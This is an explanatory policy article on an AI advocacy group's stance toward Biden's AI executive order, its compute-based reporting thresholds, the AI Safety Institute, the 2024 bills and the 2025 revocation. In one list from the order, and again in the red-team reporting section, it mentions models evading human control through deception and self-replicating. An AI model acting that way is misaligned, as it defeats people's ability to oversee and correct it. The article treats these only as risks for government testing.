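# Americans for Responsible Innovation on Biden's AI executive order and its 2025 revocation

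## Background: the executive order and Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that lobbies for public-interest rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main act on AI. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. ARI has supported two policies associated with the order. One is a requirement that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, tell the government what they are building and what their safety tests have found. The other is a federal institute that tests such models itself.

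Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Under Secretary of the Army, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. It is a 501(c)(4) organization, a kind of nonprofit that US tax law allows to lobby as its main activity. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* says the group wants to help policymakers protect the public from harm while continuing to foster innovation. ARI takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. Its donors include the Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and the founders, who also provided the seed money. In September 2026, ARI opened an arm to lobby in all 50 states, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

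No ARI statement from the time of the signing is known, and one is unlikely because the founders were still setting the group up. They introduced it to the public on 6 March 2024, four months after Biden signed the order. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) listed three areas of work (current harms such as algorithmic bias, national security, and emerging risks) and did not mention the order. But according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), the group's first proposals built on Biden's approach of governing AI through existing federal bodies. ARI wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards and has no regulatory role. It also wanted "know your customer" checks, borrowed from banking, on who rents American cloud computers to train AI models.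 Biden had already told the Commerce Department to write a similar rule for foreign customers. ARI also proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, modeled on the one Congress created for auditors of company accounts, which went further than anything in the order's sections on AI safety.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive by which a President sets policy for the federal government. No statute grants a general power to issue one, but the power is considered an inherent part of the office (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order has the force of law only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the President authority over the matter. For instance, a President cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

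The next President can generally undo an order by signing another one. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. None of them needed a vote in Congress. Orders appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but they take effect without waiting for publication.

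Regulations are harder to remove than executive orders. An agency that wants to repeal a final rule normally has to propose the repeal, take public comments and defend its reasons, in court if necessary. How well Biden's AI policy would last therefore depended on how much of it agencies had turned into final rules, or Congress had turned into law, before he left office.

### Who had to report, and what

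In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions in the order for over 50 federal entities. The actions covered eight policy areas, including safety and security, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Most were instructions to agencies to write guidance, run a pilot project or report back, but section 4.2 also placed duties on private companies.

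The main duty fell on any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The definition, in the text that the Federal Register published in 2023 as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, has several parts. The model learns from broad data, generally without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and works across a wide range of contexts. And it performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

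- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards that stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

Such a company had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. It had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how it protected them, since anyone who steals the weights has in effect stolen the model. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries and try to elicit harmful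 behavior, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives.

NIST had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on specific dangers: helping with biological weapons, discovering software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replicating. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to run a test, and it did not let the Commerce Department delay or forbid a release, so the reporting duty was much weaker than a licensing scheme.

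The order separately required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This applied whether or not the owner trained models on it.

### The thresholds

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, and nobody can be sure of that until someone has trained and tested it. But Biden also wanted reports on training that was still being planned. The amount of computation is much easier to know in advance, so he set numerical thresholds for it, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones.

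The order measured computation in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. An operation on the kind of numbers computers use for fractions is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model exceeded the order's threshold if its training used more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A computing cluster met a separate threshold if its machines were in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

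It helps to put the numbers together. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days at full speed. Real training never keeps every chip fully busy. At 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, the same run would take about 29 days. The biological threshold would take this cluster 1,000 seconds, less than 17 minutes. So a reportable cluster was roughly one that could produce a reportable model within a month. The owner of a cluster a tenth as fast had no hardware to report, but a developer who ran it flat out for 116 days would still have had to report the model.

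These thresholds were high for 2023. Harris and Jaikaran noted that most models then in use were below the general threshold, and cited researchers' estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just short of it. The reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models and a handful of companies.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to compel these reports. The act, a 1950 Korean War law, lets Presidents act to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. Section 705 lets the President demand information from companies to carry out the law, and expressly includes studies of industrial capacity. Over the years, Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

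Biden's order was new in using section 705 of the Defense Production Act to collect information repeatedly. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, observed that the government had used the section mainly for one-off surveys, each ending in a single assessment of an industry, including one on artificial intelligence in 1994. Several prominent Republicans called Biden's use of the act unlawful, though Bullock thought the legal case against it weak.

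### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the requirement. It gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. On 26 January BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later the White House listed the use of the Defense Production Act among the order's completed 90-day actions, in a fact sheet quoted by Fox News. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described the survey as a pilot.

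The permanent version was to be a regulation, and BIS published a draft in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

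BIS had to ask about the matters Biden had listed: training plans, the security of weights and red-team results. It also reserved the right to ask about other matters, including any that bore on a model's safety or on national security. That open-endedness probably mattered more than the emails, because officials could have changed their questions as models changed, without writing a new rule each time. A company that refused to answer could have faced civil and criminal penalties. BIS would have kept the answers confidential.

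BIS kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and moved biological models to a separate survey. It also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the required link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would exclude some slower systems. The definition no longer required all the machines to be in one data center, so a company might no longer have been able to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between neighboring sites.

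BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies at first, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time, which is trivial for firms that can afford a training run of this size.

In October 2024 Bullock thought BIS would probably put some version of the rule into force unless the next administration changed course. Biden left office without a final rule. Under section 4.2, frontier developers had faced only the survey of January 2024, and the quarterly system existed only as a draft. David Robusto, an ARI policy strategist, was right to describe the rule's requirements as "theoretical" in ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, written just after the revocation.

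### The AI Safety Institute

The federal institute has a different legal history from the order. On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST. The institute would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and give researchers places to test them. It had no power to regulate. The department said that it was acting at Biden's direction and that the institute would support the duties he had just assigned to the department.

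The Commerce Department set up the institute under powers it already had, rather than under the order. Section 4.1 of the order gave NIST tasks, such as writing the red-teaming guidelines, but left open what kind of office should carry them out. The clearest evidence that Commerce relied on existing powers is NIST's notice inviting companies, universities and nonprofits to join the institute's consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). In it, NIST described the project as serving the order's priorities but cited only existing statutes as its legal authority, including one from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law almost three years before the order. The notice covers only the consortium, but Robusto also described the institute itself as "not a direct output" of the order and said it rested on longstanding Commerce authorities.

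Critics considered those authorities inadequate. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) argued that Congress had neither authorized the institute nor appropriated any money for it. The article wrongly treated the order as the institute's founding act, and the term "regulatory agency" fits poorly for a body that writes voluntary guidance. But its argument about Congress had some merit, because no statute established the institute by name, and bills to do so were still pending when the article appeared.

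By October 2024 the institute had a consortium of about 280 members and agreements with leading AI companies on research and testing. According to the Department of Commerce, it had also completed its first pre-deployment evaluation, a test of a new model before its developer released it. None of this lapsed when Trump revoked the order. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the revocation did not undo the institute's creation. But because one Secretary of Commerce had set up the institute under general powers, the next could shrink, redirect or rename it without asking Congress. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

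## What ARI supported while the order was in force: developer reporting and a federal safety institute

ARI campaigned for the AI Safety Institute through most of 2024. It has argued for developer reporting much more briefly, and its known statements on the subject came later. In *Our Priorities*, a page of recommendations, ARI calls for two kinds of mandatory reporting. Makers of the largest AI models would report so that the government can monitor what the models can do, suggest responses to the relevant agencies and reduce risks. Owners of large data centers would report so that the government can track large computing clusters.

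ARI lists the model reports under emerging risks and the data-center reports under national security, next to export controls on advanced chips and identity checks on cloud customers. The grouping suggests that ARI wants data-center reports mainly to learn who could train a powerful model, and model reports to learn what such a model can do. Both kinds of report match duties in section 4.2 of the order. ARI also wants the government to require tests of advanced generative AI for dangerous capabilities. Biden had not required such tests, so a company that ran few of them would have had few results to report under the order.

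The page is undated, but it mentions CAISI, a name that dates from June 2025, so the current wording is from after the revocation. ARI's support for developer reporting is documented only for the period after the order, as no call by ARI for such reports before 2025 is known. The closest is its March 2024 proposal for checks on cloud customers, which would have shown who was renting computers but not what they were building. ARI also has no known comment on the draft BIS rule, although other advocacy groups submitted theirs.

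### Objections to the reporting rule

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made a detailed legal case against the reporting duty. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his testimony to a House subcommittee, he argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act. Presidents typically use the act to make companies fill government contracts first, and sometimes to pay for more production capacity. They have used its power to demand information mostly to find out where such spending is needed. Biden was not trying to buy AI or increase its supply, and Chilson thought new duties on large models would, if anything, discourage companies from producing them.

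Chilson also considered the act an emergency power and saw no emergency. American companies led the field, and Biden's own order described AI as advancing rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage. The reporting duties also had no end date. Congress was already considering 78 AI bills, so Chilson thought the President was making a decision that belonged to legislators.

BIS answered part of this six months later, when it published the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI models and would need the most capable ones to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know how many companies were developing such models, in case it needed to stimulate development. It also had to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use, which, on this reasoning,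 red-team results would help it judge.

Bullock defended the rule by arguing that nothing in the statute limits information-gathering to one-off surveys. He also argued that Presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. He acknowledged that the unease was long-standing. In 1992, George H. W. Bush objected to collecting industrial data under the act in peacetime, just after signing its renewal.

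Bullock makes the stronger legal argument, but Chilson's point about Congress is harder to dismiss, and some of the rule's supporters shared it. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, backed the reports and urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. ARI is not known to have replied to Chilson at the time, though in 2026 it called for reporting under the same act.

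Business groups objected mainly to the workload. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year was too low because each report would need people from computing, model testing, sales forecasting and legal teams. It asked for one report a year. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* made the same complaint and suggested reporting once or twice a year, with 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions.

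Both groups used a figure of 333 hours per company, which holds only if all 15 companies had to report. If only five did, the figure would be 1,000 hours. Even if BIS underestimated the total by a factor of ten, it would be 50,000 hours, or roughly five full-time employees at each of five companies, which is still a small expense for a frontier developer.

The rule's timetable helps to show how often companies should report, because each notice would cover the next six months. Two notices a year would cover the whole year, so the government would have lost fairly little by granting Anthropic's request for semiannual reports, which Bullock describes. With one notice a year, a company could plan, start and finish a large training run in the months that no notice covered, and BIS would learn of it afterward. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence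 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed extra reports on significant unexpected developments and a schedule based on how long large training runs usually take.

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that BIS should base its thresholds on performance rather than computation. It said a model trained with enormous computation may pose little threat, while one trained with less may perform better and be more dangerous. It also pointed out that the AI Safety Institute's own draft guidance assessed risk by capability. The Center worried about open-source projects too, because their many contributors may not know who "owns" a model they built together.

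The fear for open-source projects was probably overdone. The rule applied to whoever carried out a training run above the threshold, not to everyone who later used the model, and BIS described all the companies it expected the rule to cover as well-resourced. The point about computation is stronger, though a performance threshold could not have given advance notice of training. The computation threshold also decided only who had to answer questions, and the answers would have covered what the model could do.

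The rule would have missed dangerous models trained below its computation thresholds. BIS said it would update the thresholds, but it would have had to learn about such models some other way. ARI's later *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended that the government pick developers for review instead of individual models, because a system's abilities now come from a combination of the underlying model, the software around it and computing power.

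### Three letters to Congress

The institute attracted a much broader coalition. Even the Center for Data Innovation signed all three letters to Congress that ARI helped lead in 2024.

ARI wrote the first, on 23 April, with the software trade group BSA, the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists and the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge. They asked Congress to grant the $48 million that NIST had requested for AI-related work, including the institute's, and expressed concern about recent cuts to the agency. Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request*, counted more than 90 signers, while the Federation of American Scientists (2024) counted more than 80.

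Funding would let the institute hire people, but the next administration could still close it. ARI asked Congress to authorize the institute in statute, this time with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies. On 29 July they wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House committees responsible for NIST, two days before the Senate committee was due to vote on a bill. More than 45 organizations signed the letter, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024).

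The argument was mainly commercial. Many businesses see the potential of AI but hold back because they are unsure of the risks, and companies outside the technology industry often cannot design their own tests. If experts from industry and government agree on voluntary standards, these companies can use them. The signers saw NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage. They did not say why, but presumably a company will discuss the flaws in its products more freely with an agency that cannot fine it. They also repeated the institute's line that "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation," which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*.

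Each step of the argument is plausible, but the evidence was thin. The signers cited a survey in which about half of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier to using AI, and about half named regulatory uncertainty. Voluntary standards might help with privacy, but they do much less to reduce uncertainty about future law. The argument also has little to do with frontier models. A retailer choosing a chatbot wants to know whether it will give customers wrong answers, and gains little from testing whether the next frontier model can help someone make a weapon.

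This framing helps to explain how OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, a data-analysis company, could sign beside groups that worry about catastrophe. All three gain if cautious customers start buying AI. With a voluntary institute, they could choose what to contribute and help write the tests. Groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice had a different reason to want the institute. It would give the government people who could test AI models, and a later Congress might give those people stronger powers, though companies could sign in the hope that Congress never would.

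On 21 October ITI and ARI (2024) wrote again, this time to the party leaders in both chambers, with more than 60 signers, who now included Anthropic, Google and Lockheed Martin. The signers now appealed to international rivalry, warning that other countries were setting up their own institutes and that the United States risked letting them write the rules. They were also more direct about frontier models, asking for an institute focused on research and on testing models before deployment. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called authorization "the single most important AI policy" that Congress could pass before the end of the year.

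### The two bills

By then a bill had passed committee in each chamber. The Senate's was S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, a Republican. It would have given NIST 90 days to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the institute could assess AI systems using information that was public or that companies volunteered, and would support the development of voluntary testing standards. It could not share material that a company marked as confidential, and the bill gave it no new enforcement authority.

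Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a similar body called the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The center's work would have included assessing how AI could endanger the economy or national security, and Congress would have received reports on its budget and goals. ARI endorsed this bill too, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

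Tsalidis and Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared the bills in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?* (2024). Their organization had signed the July letter, but they thought that relying on voluntary cooperation would limit either body. They also wanted the government to do its own red-teaming. The House bill came closer to this because it listed red-teaming among the evaluations that the center would conduct, while the Senate's institute would only have supported red-teaming.

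Neither bill would have written the order's reporting duty into law, so Trump could still have ended developer reporting on his first day in office even if Congress had passed one of them.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, led the opposition to S. 4178 and drafted an amendment to replace the whole bill. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that the amendment would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations included in Biden's order and required congressional approval for any major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The committee still approved S. 4178 by voice vote on 31 July. According to MeriTalk, the committee accepted a Cruz amendment barring agencies from including in their AI policies the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist.

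Cruz's main charge was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to oversee it. In an opening statement that the committee published as *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government, and then applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from competition.

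Companies that the institute would test lobbied for it, which raises a fair question about whom it would serve. But this kind of regulatory capture works by raising competitors' costs, and S. 4178 did not require companies to do anything. The October signers also included EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which support open AI development and would probably have been harmed by such a scheme.

Chilson had described a more convincing route, in which voluntary guidance gradually becomes compulsory. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, often uses best practices to decide whether a company has treated customers unfairly. Courts could likewise adopt NIST's testing standards when deciding whether a developer had been negligent. Large companies that helped write those standards would then have shaped rules that small companies had to follow.

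Even so, both parties expected a version of the bills to pass in the last weeks of 2024. "I'm very optimistic," Obernolte said in NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. The most likely route was the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. But Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported in December that party leaders had failed to agree on an AI package for it. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), a few Republican senators had held out, including Cruz, who saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach.

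H.R. 9497 did not advance past its committee vote of 11 September. Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the full Senate on 18 December, the last action listed in GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Both bills lapsed when the new Congress began on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump revoked the order.

### Would repeal have ended the institute?

Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. In October, Carson told Axios that agencies had spent a year drawing up guidelines, memos and reports, and that whoever won the election, "it won't make sense to throw those specs away and start from scratch." This was sensible advice about guidance that agencies had already finished, but it applied less well to the reporting rule, which was still a draft.

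ARI's Chris MacKenzie argued the same month that repealing the order would dismantle the institute. But the institute did not depend on the order and survived the revocation, though later with fewer staff and a new name. In May 2026, as ARI noted in its letter to the White House, the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on national security testing of their models. MacKenzie's mistake was common. MeriTalk and NOTUS had both reported that the order created the institute. ARI's own David Robusto corrected the mistake in January 2025.

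The claim may also have been poor tactics. ARI needed Republican votes, and Cruz was opposing the bills because he associated them with Biden. Tying the institute's survival to Biden's order can only have strengthened that association. ARI could have warned about what the next Secretary of Commerce might do to the institute, which would have been more accurate and would not have required mentioning the order.

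## The revocation in January 2025 and ARI's reaction

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) canceled it along with 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda. Trump opened the document by attacking diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", and gave no reason related to AI. He told his domestic and economic policy directors to review agency actions taken under all 78 and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate.

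On the same day, Trump barred agencies from proposing or issuing any rule without approval from an official he had appointed. Agencies also had to withdraw rules awaiting publication and consider a 60-day delay for rules that had not yet taken effect. The White House's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025) defines "rule" to include draft regulations and general policy guidance, so the freeze also applied to the BIS reporting rule.

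Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, dealt only with AI. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the aim as sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how the government uses and buys AI.

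The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) gave the administration's reasons. It called Biden's order dangerous and accused him of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It said that burdensome requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten America's technological lead, and that AI systems had to be free of ideological bias. It also credited the order of 23 January with revoking Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked three days earlier.

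Neither the fact sheet nor the new order identifies a particular requirement that was slowing anyone down. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) notes this omission in the order. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the AI company Scale and an ally of the new administration, thought Biden's order was too long but would not name a harmful part, and he strongly agreed with some of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). The complaint about burdens makes more sense as a prediction about the quarterly reports in BIS's draft rule.

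### "A strong foundation" and "a placeholder"

ARI responded on the day of the revocation. In *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie quoted Gastfriend as seeing "a strong foundation for Trump to advance American AI policy", dating back to "Trump's first AI executive order four years ago". Gastfriend neither defended Biden's order nor criticized Trump for revoking it. He thought the effect on agencies depended on what Trump told them to do next.

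No single order fits Gastfriend's description. Gastfriend probably meant the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Trump signed almost six years before the revocation. It was his first AI order, as the White House also states in its fact sheet, and it deals with national AI policy as a whole. The order he signed four years before the revocation, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), was not his first, and it concerns only the government's own use of AI. "Four years ago" may have been a loose reference to Trump's first term, which had ended exactly four years earlier.

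Trump's 2019 order supports part of what ARI wanted. It told NIST to write a plan, within 180 days, for federal involvement in technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI, which is a fair precedent for an institute that writes voluntary standards. But neither of Trump's first-term orders required AI developers to tell the government anything, so neither supported the case for developer reporting.

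Gastfriend's comment on Executive Order 14179 was equally mild. In ARI's second statement, *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie quoted him calling the order "a placeholder" until the administration had time to develop a full strategy. He added that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies, so the new instruction should not surprise anyone.

He was right that a strategy would follow. The White House published its Action Plan on 23 July 2025, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), one day after the 180-day deadline. But "placeholder" understates the order, which started a review immediately and told agencies to act on the results. ARI's subheading overstated it, saying the order required agencies to freeze the AI work Biden had started. Trump had ordered a review of that work, and agencies had to stop only what failed it.

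### Whether a reporting duty had existed

MacKenzie also said in the first statement that the revocation ended a requirement for frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Within days, ARI's David Robusto described the reporting rule as a proposal that the Biden administration never finalized. The two accounts concern different things, so they don't contradict each other.

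The requirement took effect through the mandatory BIS survey of January 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer described it as in effect until the day Trump revoked the order, and Axios reported that it was "now gone". The rule Robusto meant was the permanent system intended to replace the survey.

It is harder to tell how much of the duty was still operating by January 2025, because the government kept the exchanges confidential. The Federal Register's draft *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies that had completed the survey to report any later changes. BIS would hardly have needed to add that requirement if companies were already sending updates. So Trump probably ended Biden's standing instruction to collect reports at a time when few if any were actually due.

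Trump also left in place the authority BIS had relied on. It came from the Defense Production Act and an older order, Executive Order 13603, which was not among the 78 items he revoked. The Commerce Department could still have sent developers another survey.

### Robusto's forecasts

In his explainer for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto sorted the results of Biden's order into standalone projects, guidelines, programs and regulations. Agencies had already finished the standalone projects, such as NIST's guide to managing the risks of generative AI, and he expected these to survive unless the new administration objected to a particular one. He considered the rest more vulnerable. He explained that career officials usually respond to a revoked order by starting nothing new and waiting for the new leadership to reaffirm or end each program.

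He thought the reporting rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form because Republicans in Congress objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. The rule did stall, but in September 2025 it was still among the rules at the final stage in BIS's regulatory agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The same agenda marked Biden's rule on worldwide exports of AI chips for rescission, so BIS could have flagged the reporting rule for repeal too. The listing is weak evidence that anyone meant to issue the rule, since agencies often carry old entries forward and BIS would first have had to rewrite a text that rests on a revoked order. A companion proposal, which would have required cloud companies to report foreigners training large models on American computers, was also unfinished,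 and Robusto expected the freeze to delay it in the same way.

Robusto's best forecast was that the institute would outlast the order, face intense scrutiny and receive at least a new name focused on innovation and American leadership. Four months later, its new name included the word "Innovation". He also hoped that the institute or a successor would keep developing best practices, and warned that simply closing it would leave no federal body able to test frontier models.

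The National Science Foundation's research computing pilot gives researchers computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. Robusto thought the pilot was unlikely to close immediately but might stop accepting new projects before its scheduled end in January 2026. This forecast was too cautious to be very informative, because almost any outcome short of a sudden shutdown would have fitted it.

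He was more pessimistic about OMB's guidance on government use of AI. The guidance restricted "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems, and he saw that the new administration disliked those terms. In April 2025, OMB rescinded and replaced the main memo (Mintz, 2025), and the new version merges both categories into one called "high-impact AI". Robusto had correctly predicted the change in terms, but more of the policy survived than his tone suggested. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that agencies kept their chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories of AI uses, and MeriTalk reported that they still had to follow minimum risk practices for high-impact systems.

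### Angrier critics and satisfied opponents

Other advocacy groups were much harsher than ARI. In Public Citizen's *Trump Revokes Biden’s EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, Robert Weissman, the consumer group's co-president, blamed "tech libertarian extremists" and called the revocation a giant handout to Trump's new friends in the industry. In the Center for American Progress's *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office under Biden, called the repeal self-defeating and dangerous. She also defended developer reporting, asking whether openness about safety testing had been too much to ask. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) disputed the White House's main argument, saying there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had held AI back.

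The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, came closest to ARI's position. Its chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told MeriTalk that agencies' work under the order was largely in line with Trump's first-term priorities. She said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that agencies had already written the reports Biden asked for and that anyone could still use them. ARI also made both points. But Reeve Givens praised the order for promoting responsible innovation across the government, which ARI did not do in its two statements.

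Supporters of the revocation had different aims. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that Biden had given agencies closed-door access to the most powerful models, which let them press developers for "fixes" before release. He called this an attempt to build censorship into AI. He pointed to Google's Gemini, which had generated historically inaccurate images of people, but cited no case of an official asking for such a change. The red-team results that developers had to report were about weapons, hacking and self-replication, which makes the reporting duty an odd tool for censorship.

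Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank that welcomed the revocation, also found Biden's rules vague and burdensome. Yet he considered some basic monitoring of the top AI labs "essential for national security". He was arguing for something close to developer reporting, and the new administration might listen to him. In the same article, ARI's Doug Calidas talked about discrimination instead. He said it rarely came from bad intent, companies already had good reasons to fix it, and federal standards would help them do so at lower cost.

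ARI has not explained why it was restrained, so any explanation is inference. The most likely one is tactical. The bills ARI backed had failed a month earlier, partly because of their association with Biden. Republicans now controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and an angry defense of Biden's order would have made the institute harder to save. ARI may also have believed that little had been lost, since MacKenzie described the agencies' projects as largely complete and Robusto called the immediate impact limited. That belief would explain ARI's calm about the order as a whole better than its silence about reporting, which MacKenzie had said the revocation ended. ARI may not yet have had a developed position on reporting.

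### The NIST dismissals

ARI's response became sharper in February 2025, when the institute's staff seemed about to lose their jobs. On 19 February, news outlets reported that the administration was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year, and Meyer noted that this included most of the staff at such a young institute. In *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff*, MacKenzie warned that key offices, including the institute, could lose more than half their staff. Carson called cutting costs at NIST "a gift to China" that would hurt the United States in the long run.

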